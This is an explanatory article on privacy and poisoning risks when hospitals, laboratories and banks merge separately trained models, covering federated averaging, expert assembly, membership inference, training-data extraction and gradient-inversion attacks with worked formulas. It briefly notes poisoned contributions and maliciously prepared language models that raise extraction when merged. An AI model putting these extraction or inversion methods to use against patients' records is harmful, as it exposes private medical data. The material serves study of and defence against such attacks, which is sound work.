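# Data exposure and poisoning when institutions merge separately trained models

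## How institutions combine separately trained models

Several institutions can build one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each institution, called a contributor, trains on its own records and hands over the numbers that training produces. The aggregator, which can be a party or a protocol, combines these contributions into a single model, called the merged model regardless of the method used. Hospitals use the technique for patient records that must stay on their premises, banks for payment data, and government laboratories for material they cannot easily share even with one another.

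Each institution keeps its data in place, but its contribution is computed from that data and may carry traces of individual records. Each institution also relies on a model that others helped to shape, and one of them may have done so carelessly or maliciously. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, warn that the approach "changes the locus of risk and accountability rather than eliminating it". Where the risk moves depends on how the institutions combine their models.

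### Weights and the shared starting model

A neural network turns an input into an output through many multiplications and additions. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies and adds. During training, a program measures the network's error on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If two models have the same architecture, each weight in one corresponds to a weight in the other, so anyone can average the two sets of weights.

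The quality of an averaged model depends on the weights the two original models started from. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained pairs of small digit-recognition networks, each network on its own 600 images, and averaged each pair. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same random weights, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original network. A network can store the same skill in many different arrangements of its weights, and starting from the same weights makes it likely that two networks use compatible arrangements.

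Later work found that averaging models can work poorly even when they share a starting point. In *FLEXOLMO* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues trained separate copies of a public 7-billion-parameter language model at length on mathematics, code and educational text. A plain average of the resulting models scored 39.6 across 24 tasks, higher than the public model (36.9) but lower than the mathematics model alone (42.5). In their view, this is probably because long training on such different data made the copies diverge.

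### One-shot merging

In a hypothetical example, five hospitals, A to E, want a language model to read clinical notes and flag patients who need early follow-up. Together they hold a million notes: 400,000 at A, 250,000 at B, 150,000 each at C and D, and 50,000 at E, a small clinic for a rare disease whose notes are unlike those of the other hospitals. No hospital may send its notes outside. All five start from the same public language model, and a regional health agency acts as aggregator.

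The simplest course is one-shot merging: each hospital fine-tunes the shared model until it is finished, and the agency combines the five finished models once. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the standard description of this step. They subtract the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights and call the difference a task vector. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) writes the merging rule with a separate coefficient for each task vector:

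merged weights = starting weights + sum of (coefficient × task vector)

Suppose a single weight starts at 0.200. After local training, it is 0.210 at hospital A, 0.190 at B, 0.220 at C, 0.200 at D and 0.300 at E, so its entries in the task vectors are +0.010, −0.010, +0.020, 0 and +0.100. These entries sum to 0.120. With a coefficient of one fifth for each hospital, the merged weight is 0.200 + 0.2 × 0.120 = 0.224. Every other weight in the model is merged the same way.

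In the original experiments, which used image classifiers, adding two task vectors kept an average of 98.9% of the separate fine-tuned models' accuracy, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. The weaker average that Shi and colleagues measured shows that such figures do not carry over to long training on very different data. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by testing on held-out data, but the health agency has no patient notes to test on. It must either find its own test data or ask the hospitals to score candidate models. Asking the hospitals adds another exchange, and the method is attractive because it needs only one.

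### Federated averaging

Federated averaging replaces the single merge with many small ones. McMahan and colleagues introduced it, together with the name "federated learning" for the wider approach. One round goes as follows:

1. The aggregator sends the current model to the contributors taking part in the round.
2. Each contributor trains that model on its own data, for an agreed number of passes and with an agreed batch size.
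3. Each contributor returns its new weights, or only the change in them, which is its update. The two are equivalent for an aggregator that knows which weights it sent.
4. The aggregator averages the results, giving each contributor a say in proportion to its number of training examples, and the average becomes the starting model for the next round.

If contributor k has n_k of the n total examples, the new weights are the old weights plus the sum over all contributors of (n_k / n) × update_k. This is the merging formula again, with each contributor's share of the data as its coefficient. Every round starts from the newly merged model, which keeps the contributors' models from drifting apart.

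If the five hospitals produced the changes above in one round, the weights for A to E would be 0.40, 0.25, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.05, and the parameter would move from 0.200 to 0.2095. Hospital E holds 5% of the notes but accounts for more than half of the net shift, because the rule limits its weight and not the size of its change. The rule also depends on example counts that the contributors supply.

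Either a central server or one of the contributors can combine the models. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) describes both arrangements in work at the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. In the first, a server collects the weights and averages them. In the second, called swarm learning, a randomly chosen laboratory receives the others' weights and averages them. The project uses the server for its larger models because averaging needs several copies of a model in memory, and a single copy of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 130 gigabytes. Its comparison runs took eight rounds. Carlson reports that the constant synchronisation between server and contributors is a source of training failures, especially at large scale.

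### Assembling experts

FlexOlmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, combines separately trained models in a design called mixture of experts, without joint training rounds or averaging the contributors' weights. In an ordinary language model, each layer contains one feed-forward network, a block that processes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the same way. In a mixture of experts, the layer contains several such blocks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token, passes the token to the few with the highest scores and blends their outputs.

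Developers normally train router and experts together on all the data. Shi and colleagues found a way to train them apart:

1. They train a public model on public data. It then stays frozen and serves as an anchor.
2. Each data owner builds a small mixture with two experts, both copied from the public model. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The owner trains only the other copy, on its own data, so that this expert develops alongside the public one.
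3. The owner also trains a router embedding, a list of numbers that the router compares with each token to produce the expert's score. It starts as the average of numerical summaries of sample documents from the owner's data.
4. The aggregator places all the experts side by side and stacks their router embeddings. No joint training follows.

Since the experts never competed with each other during training, each gets a small penalty in the scoring, and the public expert takes over where no other beats it by enough. When the researchers trained the experts without the anchor, the average score over 24 tasks was 38.8, compared with 46.7 for the full method. An optional last step, which tunes the router on public documents that resemble the owners' private ones, raised the score to 47.8. A model trained on the pooled data reached 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with about twice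 as much. Keeping the data apart therefore reduced performance only modestly, at least in this test, which involved no hospital or bank and used data sets that the researchers had assembled themselves to stand in for closed collections.

An owner that wants to leave can ask to have its expert and router embedding removed, and the rest of the model will still work. In the five-hospital case, this would remove every weight that Hospital E trained. Copies of the assembled model that others had already downloaded would still contain those weights. If the agency had tuned the router with the look-alike public documents that E chose, that tuning would still affect the remaining router.

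The three methods expose different things to different parties.

| Method | What leaves the institution | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot merging | Finished weights or the task vector | Once | The aggregator sees each contribution; contributors and users see the merged model |
| Federated averaging | An update or full local weights, plus the number of examples | Every round | The aggregator sees each update unless the protocol hides it; contributors see the merged model of every round |
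| Assembling experts | One expert and one router embedding; for optional tuning, also a selection of public documents | Once, and again if the owner revises its expert | The aggregator and anyone who holds the assembled model's weights |

An assembled model keeps each expert intact instead of blending the contributions as averaging does, so anyone with the files can inspect each expert separately. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data use formal privacy protection during training, because they were able to extract a small share of training documents in their own test.

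### What current projects exchange

The better-documented institutional projects of 2025 and 2026 exchange weights in rounds. The three weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, have built a prototype called Chandler. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), Chandler collects the updated weights at each phase of training, averages them and sends the result back for the next phase. A memorandum of understanding between the laboratories covers the transfer of weights. The researchers are still working on how to keep the model from memorising the data.

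In the Cancer AI Alliance, four US cancer centres (Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins) are running eight pilot projects. Fred Hutch (2026) describes a project to predict which patients with bone metastases need early radiation. Each participating centre trains the model on roughly 70% of its de-identified records and sends the weights and performance measures to a central location for merging. Researchers then test the updated model on the remaining 30%. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI, 2026) announced that four centres in its own consortium are jointly training MedGemma, a medical language model, to match patients with clinical trials.

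Taiwan's health ministry runs a national federated learning platform. udn's *衛福部啟動高算力暨聯邦學習平台 16家醫院完成聯邦運算試行*, a Taiwanese news report on the launch, explains that hospitals receive the model, train it on site and return the results to the ministry for integration. Sixteen hospitals completed the trial through four medical centres and their branches, and the ministry has also sent a model to Mahidol University in Thailand for a trial. It is unclear from the report whether the "results" are weights, updates or performance figures. Public descriptions are often this vague, which matters because an accuracy figure reveals far less about patients than a full set of weights.

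Canada's Digital Health Discovery Platform separates searching for data from training models on it. As described in the platform's paper, *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, the central hub receives only table names, record counts, date ranges and similar metadata. A researcher who finds suitable data needs each hospital's approval before any model is sent to its records. The platform's operators state that a federated architecture cannot guarantee privacy on its own, and that even metadata or a trained model may reveal sensitive information.

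Banks have been more cautious with real records. Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries much of the world's interbank messaging, tested federated learning with 13 financial institutions on ten million artificial transactions. The joint model caught twice as many known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. This is evidence that joint training is useful, but because the transactions were artificial, it is little evidence of whether customers' data would be safe. Swift plans a second phase with real transactions.

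### A few institutions instead of millions of phones

Much of the theory of federated learning developed around mobile phones rather than institutions. McMahan and colleagues expected the number of phones to far exceed the number of examples on a typical one. They also expected phones to be often offline, to have slow connections, and to take part in only a few rounds a day. Averaging the updates did not require knowing who had sent them, so phones could send them anonymously.

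When five hospitals combine their models, each takes part in every round, so the aggregator can collect a long series of updates computed from the same patients. An average over five updates hides each one much less well than an average over a hundred thousand. Each hospital also controls a fifth of an unweighted average, far more than one phone in a million does. Honest contributors also differ systematically. Ellrott and colleagues point out that differences in equipment, record-keeping or patient mix can harm a merged model much as deliberate poisoning does. Hospital E, with its rare disease, may therefore look like an attacker.

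Institutions are identifiable, have lawyers and have reputations to protect. They can also sign contracts with one another before they start, which phone owners do not do. Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written agreement that settles each site's role under data-protection law, what happens when a patient withdraws consent or a site leaves, and how the group will roll the model back after a breach or poisoning. A contract can deter misconduct and assign blame for it, but cannot by itself reveal that it took place.

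### Who might attack

Five kinds of adversary matter here, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

- A curious aggregator follows the protocol to the letter but studies everything it receives. The health agency computes the correct average and, on the side, searches Hospital E's updates for traces of individual patients.
- A dishonest aggregator breaks the protocol. It might send different models to different hospitals, leave a contribution out, or return something other than the agreed average. Since participating sites often run training code that comes from outside, it might also tamper with that code.
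- A malicious contributor sends parameters designed to corrupt the merged model or to draw out information about the other hospitals' data. An intruder who has taken over an honest hospital's computers has the same powers.
- Colluding contributors share what they know with each other or with the aggregator. If A, B, C and D collude, everything in the merged model that they cannot account for came from E.
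- A user of the merged model plays no part in the training. Some users can only send queries and read the answers, while others hold the weights themselves.

The last group tends to grow. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee notes that every participant in federated learning receives a copy of the trained model, which someone could then leak or reuse outside the collaboration. Each contributor is therefore also a user, and a particularly well-informed one, because it holds the merged model from every round and knows exactly what it contributed.

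### Four separate assurances

All five adversaries can remain at work even when the data never leave the institution, as project descriptions often promise. According to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, advertising federated learning as "privacy enhancing" means that it reduces the exposure of individual-level data and partly mitigates attacks, which is a matter of degree. A hospital deciding whether to join needs to ask about four things, each of which can fail while the others hold.

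Hospitals may use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of their contributions. It is meant to prevent anyone, including the aggregator, from seeing what any one hospital sent, but it does not hide the merged model.

Training data stays private if nobody can work out, from anything the process releases, whether a given patient's record was in the training set or what it contained. Hiding each institution's contribution does not guarantee this. Even if the health agency learns only the average of the contributions, the merged model might still complete a user's sentence with a line from one of Hospital E's notes. Conversely, the agency might read a patient's details out of an update even if the finished model reveals nothing.

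The combination is correct if the merged model results from applying the agreed rule to the contributions the hospitals sent. A dishonest aggregator could make it incorrect even when every hospital is honest and no record leaks.

The contributions may also be sound, meaning that each came from suitable data through the agreed training, without sabotage or serious error. Averaging the models correctly does not ensure this. The exact average of four good contributions and one poisoned one is still a bad model, and a hospital that accidentally mislabelled half its records can do similar damage.

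Two of these assurances are hard to provide together. To judge whether Hospital E's contribution is sound, the agency would like to examine it, compare it with the others and perhaps test it alone. If the protocol hides the contribution to protect E's patients, the agency cannot do any of this without some further mechanism.

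## What a finished model's weights reveal about its training data

Hospital E can follow the agreed protocol and still reveal more about its training data than it intends. How much someone can learn from its model's weights depends on what they are looking for and what they already know.

### Membership, extraction and group properties

For example, one record at Hospital E is the discharge note of a 46-year-old woman with the rare disease the clinic treats. The note lists her drugs and telephone number.

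Membership inference means judging whether a patient's note was in the training data. The attacker must already have the note, or a good part of it, and learns only whether it was included. Since everyone in Hospital E's training set has the disease, learning that her note was included confirms her diagnosis. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. A published model predicts from routine blood tests whether cancer immunotherapy will work, so showing that a person's data was used to train it also shows that the person has cancer. If a model was trained on the general population, learning that someone's data was included may be harmless.

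Data extraction means making the model output text from its training data. An attacker may give the model only the opening line of the woman's note and learn the names of her drugs or her telephone number from the continuation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) call membership inference the least revealing kind of attack and consider extraction more dangerous because it returns secrets word for word.

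An attacker can also infer properties of the whole group, for instance that a third of Hospital E's patients abandoned treatment within a year. Removing the woman's note would barely change that figure, so it reveals almost nothing about her in particular. The hospital may still consider the figure confidential, and an insurer could use it against every patient with the disease.

All of this is possible with a finished model. The updates that contributors send during joint training also allow reconstruction, which computes training records directly from the values in those updates.

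### Why a record leaves a trace

The note's trace in the weights is the difference between the model Hospital E trained and the one it would have trained without the note. The weights contain no readable copy of it. In a membership attack, the attacker tries to tell which of these two models they have.

When a language model trains on the note, the program adjusts the weights to make each token more probable given the tokens before it. Most of these adjustments also suit thousands of other notes. The model learns from many patients' records that "pressure" often follows "blood", and nobody can trace that to any one record. Only the woman's own note pushes the model towards the digits of her telephone number, so anything it retains of them comes from that note. Carlini and colleagues point out that a language model would do best at its training task by recalling the training text perfectly.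 The volume of text usually keeps models far from perfect recall.

A model can memorise training text even when its error on that text is close to its error on fresh data. Developers used to look for memorisation by checking for a large gap between the two, known as overfitting, which suggests that the model has learned particular examples instead of general patterns. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model whose training error was only about 10% below its test error. Of 1,800 outputs they selected as suspicious, more than 600 were exact copies of training text, including one that contained a person's name, address and telephone number.

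Some memorisation is also to be expected on theoretical grounds, which Knolle and colleagues use to explain their results. Where data contain many rare cases, a model has to fit the unusual records in order to predict well on new ones. If a disease appears in a single training note, the model can use only what it retained from that note when the next such patient arrives. Memorisation is then part of what makes Hospital E's contribution useful, and more careful training cannot simply remove it. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) also notes that small hospital cohorts often lead to models with high memorisation, which is a further disadvantage for a clinic of Hospital E's size.

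### FlexOlmo's extraction test

Shi and colleagues measured how much training data could be extracted from FlexOlmo, the model that places separately trained experts side by side. They sampled 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and took a passage of 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, from each. The model then generated ten 256-token continuations of each passage, with some randomness in word choice.

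They counted a document as extracted if at least one of the ten continuations scored 0.9 or higher on normalised Levenshtein similarity to the original. This measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and scales the result so that 1 means identical. A score of 0.9 allows roughly one change for every ten characters.

| Model tested | Documents extracted | Share |
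|---|---|---|
| Public model that never saw the mathematics data | 10 | 0.1% |
| Mathematics expert alone, tested as a complete model | 160 | 1.6% |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert included | 70 | 0.7% |
| Control, deliberately overfitted with 100 passes over the data | 6,000 | 60% |

The control confirms that the test detects extensive memorisation. The public model's 0.1% is the rate at which a model can produce a matching text without having trained on it, perhaps because the text is formulaic or also appears elsewhere. Training on the data therefore accounts for most of the other extractions, though there were few of them.

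Shi and colleagues consider their rates a likely upper bound. They chose the mathematics data because it was their smallest closed collection and its expert trained on it three times instead of once, both of which favour memorisation. That argument applies to their own collections and attack, but not to an attacker who makes a thousand attempts per document, or one who wants a single telephone number, whether or not the rest of the passage matches.

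The 0.7% figure also understates what the aggregator can do. It applies to someone who queries the assembled model, where the public expert and the other contributors' experts help shape each answer. The aggregator, or anyone who downloads the assembled model, can run the mathematics expert without the others. The 1.6% figure is a better guide to what they could extract, though an imperfect one. Shi and colleagues obtained it from an ordinary model in which training could change every weight, whereas a FlexOlmo contributor trains only its expert and router embedding. Contributors also cannot count on merging to dilute what a model has memorised. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) found that merging with a maliciously prepared model can raise extraction.

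If the 0.7% applied to Hospital E's 50,000 notes, 350 of them would be extractable, but the percentage doesn't show which ones. They might be discharge instructions that appear in every file, or notes on the clinic's most unusual patients.

### The patients behind a low average

Knolle and colleagues (*Nature*, June 2026) measured exposure patient by patient in seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin images, retinal images, mammograms, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. The smallest held 16,523 skin images and the largest 418,007 emergency records.

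For each dataset they trained 200 diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore seen any given record and about 100 had not. The researchers took explicit steps against overfitting, and the models diagnosed almost as well as published ones. They then compared how confident the two sets of models were about the correct diagnosis for that record, and calculated

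record's score = Φ( (mean confidence with the record − mean confidence without it) / √(variance with + variance without) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the confidences are on a logarithmic scale that makes their distribution roughly bell-shaped. The score is the probability that a model trained on the record assigns higher confidence to it than a model trained without it. A score of 0.5 means an attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attacker is always right.

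Suppose both variances are 1. If training on an ordinary X-ray raises the mean confidence from 2.0 to 2.1, the score is 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. If training on a very unusual X-ray raises it from 0 to 3, the score is 0.98. Identifying any one record as training data reveals that the patient was in the training set, so Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the highest score among that patient's records.

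In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed, even though the usual overall measure was close to the level of random guessing. For example, if 990 patients have a score of 0.50 and ten have a score of 0.98, the average is about 0.505. A hospital that looked only at the average would conclude that nobody was at risk.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, no patient reached a score of 0.95 with a small network. One in 10,000 did with a bigger network of the same type, and one in 1,000 did with a vision transformer, a larger and newer design. When the transformer worked on sharper images, the figure rose to one in ten. This last model had also been trained earlier on 14 million everyday photographs, so the models differed in more than size. The chest X-rays showed a similar trend at lower rates.

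To find out who was most exposed, the researchers examined the 1% of records with the highest scores. In the emergency data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared 126% more often than their share of the dataset would predict. Black patients appeared 31% more often and cancer patients 18% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost thirteen times as often as expected, although the models had learned only to classify breast density and had no direct access to tumour findings. Small groups tended to be overrepresented, but the correlation was only weak to moderate, so group size explains at most part of the pattern. Patients with a rare disease at a small clinic such as Hospital E fit this risk profile.

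How serious this is depends on how much the attacker must already know. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not a privacy risk in itself, but would be far more concerning if it worked with much less information about the person. Knolle and colleagues tested this on the emergency records by giving the attacker only a patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs on arrival, which a referring doctor or an insurer could plausibly know. The attack became less successful overall, but some patients remained highly exposed.

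They also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models, using a third public model for comparison, without training any models themselves. The overall scores were 0.61 and 0.65. This shows that the attack requires little computation, but it is weaker evidence that the models memorised individual patients' records. The training records came from one hospital and the comparison records from another, so the scores may partly reflect differences between the hospitals' images.

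All these attacks need only a finished model's outputs, so federated learning offers no protection against them, as Knolle and colleagues point out. Someone who holds the weights is in a stronger position because they can query the model privately without limit and inspect everything inside it. In Knolle and colleagues' tests, training with differential privacy reduced the risk for all patients.

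### Extraction counted document by document

The *Nature* study covered models that classify and left open whether models that write text expose people just as unevenly. *Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. Maricato took 500 documents, each containing a real email address or telephone number, from the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models from 2023. For each document, he gave the model the text immediately before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations.

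A model might produce a widely published address in any context, so Maricato repeated the query with an unrelated opening and counted a leak only if the address or number appeared after its own text and not after the unrelated opening. By this standard, the largest model he tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked the exact identifier from 83 of the 500 documents, or 16.6%. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, did so for 5.6% of them. Between the smallest and largest models, the rate rose from 4.0% to 12.1% in ordinary prose and from 12.6% to 35.8% in code and similar text.

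The 16.6% is compatible with the 0.7% for FlexOlmo because the tests differed. Maricato picked documents that contained an identifier, made more attempts and needed only a short string to match, whereas Shi and colleagues looked for near-copies of long passages. His result is closer to what would worry the woman at Hospital E, but it comes from a preprint on older models trained on public text, and results for clinical notes may differ.

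Maricato also tested the usual overall measure of membership inference and found it misleading. On one popular benchmark, a simple classifier that used only the words in each text, without querying the language model, separated training texts from others with a score of 0.97. The two sets of texts came from different periods and differed in content, so a high score on that benchmark need not reflect memorisation. On a cleaner benchmark, sampling from the model added nothing significant to the word-based classifier's results, so an audit that reported only this measure would have missed all 83 leaks.

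### Traces in the choice of experts

Mixture-of-experts models hold another kind of trace of their training data in how they route tokens. Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, counted the tokens the router sent to each expert in each layer. After fine-tuning on a dataset, the counts formed a stable pattern characteristic of that data, and about 1,000 documents or fewer were enough to see it.

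They then tried to recover the pattern without the data. They had the fine-tuned model write 5,000 texts with no prompt, kept the ten that looked most like memorised material, and recorded which experts had produced them. For Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, the match between the recovered and true lists of most-used experts scored from 0.33 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match, depending on how they picked the ten texts. A real attacker could not check the answer, so they would not know which way of picking was best.

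The pattern also identified the field of the data more reliably than the dataset. Some recovered patterns were more like those of a different dataset from the same field than those of the actual training data. The method is therefore a form of group inference. It might suggest that an institution trained on clinical guidelines or on code, but it doesn't identify any patient. An attacker may not need this method for a FlexOlmo-style model, because each contributor's router embedding summarises its documents and probably indicates their subject.

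### Sharing fewer layers

If weights carry traces of the training data, a contributor can try to reveal less by sharing fewer weights. In partial model merging, each institution fine-tunes a complete model but shares only the early layers for merging. It keeps the last layers and attaches them to the merged layers when it uses the model. *An Empirical Study on the Resilience of Partial Merging*, which Wu, Hao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined what this protects. In their tests on one image model, merging 75% of the layers preserved at least 86% of the accuracy of a full merge.

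The attacker is another contributor who follows the protocol but wants to copy the victim's private layers. It sends the victim's model about 100 queries and trains substitute layers until the answers match. Success depended heavily on what the attacker knew beforehand. On a texture-recognition task, an attacker who knew nothing about the victim's layers or data built a copy with 2% accuracy, no better than chance. One who had the victim's shared layers and knew the structure of the private ones reached 85%, well above the partially merged model's 53%. But with a larger model and a satellite-image task, the same knowledge produced a copy with 53% accuracy, compared with 95% for the merged model.

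Wu and colleagues conclude that partial merging reduces exposure but does not guarantee privacy. They recommend having a trusted party do the merging so that contributors never see one another's shared layers. In the five-hospital case, the health agency would still hold every hospital's shared layers.

The experiments measured how well someone can copy a model's behaviour, not whether they can recover records from it. The layers that Hospital E sends would still have been trained on its patients' notes, and the results don't show how much of the woman's note would remain in the layers it keeps private. Withholding layers is a sensible precaution where accuracy allows it, but it is not evidence that the hospital's patients are safe.

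### Are weights personal data?

How European Union law treats a model's weights also depends on what they reveal about the training data. If the weights count as personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Hospital E needs a legal basis to send them to the health agency, and patients have rights over them. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous weights.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data cannot always be considered anonymous and that authorities should assess each claim of anonymity individually (EDPB, 2024). According to Enzai's *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models*, a model can count as anonymous if there is little likelihood of anyone identifying, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went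 into it, or of anyone extracting such data through queries. The opinion does not bind companies, but Enzai expects national authorities to follow it.

The law firm Slaughter and May writes in *AI development meets GDPR* that authorities should also consider how likely someone is to extract the model itself. When institutions merge models, the aggregator doesn't need to extract them, because each contributor gives it their weights.

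Under later draft guidance, the answer depends on what the party holding the data can realistically do with it, so the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another. The EDPB adopted the draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in July 2026, and it is open for public consultation until 30 October. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) describes the draft's approach as "relative", and the EU's Court of Justice endorsed that approach in *EDPS v SRB*.

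If authorities apply this reasoning to weights, whether Hospital E's weights count as anonymous could depend on who has access to them. A member of the public who can only query the merged model may have no realistic way to identify anyone. Hospital A treated some of the same patients and holds their records, which are what a membership attack requires. The health agency has Hospital E's weights before merging. A claim of anonymity would have to hold for each of these parties and for the most exposed patients. An average attack score close to guessing cannot establish that.

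## What updates reveal during joint training

In one-shot merging, Hospital E hands over a finished model, which is the result of thousands of small adjustments. In federated averaging, the health agency receives an update from the hospital every round, and an update can reveal more about the hospital's data than a finished model does. An update may reflect only a small batch of notes, so each note accounts for a larger share of it. The agency also knows which weights the hospital started from, so it can attribute the whole change to that hospital's data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) describes the ability to watch individual updates over time as the aggregator's unique advantage.

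A curious aggregator can exploit all this without breaking the protocol. An aggregator that sends out manipulated models can extract substantially more, but *TIGER* (2026) points out that contributors who inspect the model may notice.

### One layer and one record

Each training step uses a gradient, which lists, for every weight, how fast the loss (the model's error on the batch) would rise if that weight increased slightly. In FedSGD, the simplest form of joint training, each contributor takes one step per round, so its update is the gradient times a negative constant.

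Consider a layer that computes z = Wx + b, where x is a patient's record as a list of numbers, W holds the weights and b holds an added constant, or bias, for each output. Write δ for the error signal, the rate at which the loss changes with the output z. Raising weight W_ij by a tiny amount raises output z_i by x_j times that amount. Raising b_i raises z_i by the amount itself. Therefore:

gradient for W_ij = δ_i × x_j

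gradient for b_i = δ_i

Dividing the first by the second leaves x_j. A single output with a non-zero error is enough to recover the entire record.

Suppose a patient has two earlier admissions and three current drugs, so x = (2, 3), and the error is 0.5. The weight gradient is (1.0, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5, so dividing the first by the second gives (2, 3). If the program multiplies the gradients by 0.1 and subtracts the results from the weights and bias, the agency sees changes of −0.10 and −0.15 in the weights and −0.05 in the bias. Dividing these changes still gives (2, 3), so the agency does not need to know the multiplier.

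*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which surveys and re-tests such attacks, derives a similar result for networks with several layers of this kind. Models that predict from tables of patient data often begin with such a layer.

Concern about reconstruction has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The national privacy authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project did not continue. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) recounts the case and adds that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

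### Batches and repeated steps

A training step normally uses a batch of records and averages their gradients. If the batch also includes a second patient with x = (4, 1) and an error of 0.25, the averaged weight gradient becomes (1.0, 0.875) and the averaged bias gradient becomes 0.375. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives about (2.67, 2.33), a blend of the two patients. If the second error were −0.25 instead, the division would give (0, 5), which resembles neither patient.

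A real layer has many outputs, and each mixes the same records in different proportions. If one output has a non-zero error for only one record in the batch, the division returns that record exactly. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) builds on the resemblance between these mixtures and erasure-correcting codes, which let a receiver rebuild lost data from mixtures of the original pieces. The decoder finds a mixture with only one unknown piece, subtracts that piece from the other mixtures, and repeats.

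The attack recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The attacker only had to observe one FedSGD round of an honestly trained network. Earlier single-round attacks of this algebraic type recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even when the attacker controlled the network's parameters. Large batches therefore don't reliably protect training data when contributors take one step per round.

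In federated averaging, contributors usually take many training steps before sending an update. With 50 notes per batch, one pass over Hospital E's notes takes 1,000 steps, and one pass over Hospital A's takes 8,000. The agency receives only the total change in weights, not the intermediate weights from which each later step starts, so it cannot easily separate the contributions of individual steps.

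In the one-layer example, training repeatedly on a single patient would not protect that patient's record. After ten repetitions, the weight and bias changes would have grown in proportion, so their quotient would still be (2, 3). The protection comes from mixing in other patients and, in deeper networks, from the intermediate weights that the agency cannot see.

### Searching for inputs that fit

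When simple division fails, an attacker can search for an input that would have produced the observed update. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method, called gradient matching, in 2019. The attacker looks for

the record x′ and label y′ that minimise distance(gradient computed from x′ and y′, observed gradient)

The search starts from random noise. The attacker feeds the noise through the same model, compares the resulting gradient with the observed one, changes the noise slightly to bring the two gradients closer, and repeats this thousands of times.

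The first demonstrations used small, simple networks. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues obtained larger and clearer pictures by comparing gradient directions and favouring images in which neighbouring pixels are similar. Later researchers assumed the attacker had additional resources, such as internal statistics from the contributor's training or an image generator trained on similar data. According to Valadi and colleagues, the basic search has hardly changed since 2019, and most progress has come from easier test conditions or extra information.

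Du and colleagues prove a mathematical limit on reconstructing a batch from its gradient. If the batch contains more numbers than the gradient, at least one different batch produces exactly the same gradient. For example, 64 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels contain about 9.6 million numbers, so the gradient of a model with fewer parameters cannot determine the images uniquely. Du and colleagues expect attacks to fail well before this limit.

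Researchers disagree about why the search so often fails below it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, blame the search method. They argue that the noisy pictures from earlier attacks do not reproduce the observed gradient, so the search must have stopped before reaching a solution. Their attack, FedLeak, matches only the largest half of the gradient's entries and steers away from regions where small changes to the image have erratic effects.

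Valadi and colleagues think the gradients of many modern models contain too little usable information. They tested this by starting the search from the true image with varying amounts of noise added. For three of five architectures, the final image was only about as good as the starting one. For the other two, the search succeeded from any starting point. The result supports their explanation for the first three models, though they say it does not settle the question.

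### Tests under realistic conditions

Two studies measured how reconstruction worsens as the contributor takes more local steps. Du and colleagues used batches of four tiny photographs and repeated the step on the same batch. Fan and colleagues used batches of 16 microscope images of lung and colon tissue.

| Local steps | Du and colleagues: perceptual distance (lower is closer) | Fan and colleagues: pixel similarity in decibels (higher is closer) |
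|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 18.40 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 16.74 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 15.57 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 14.34 |
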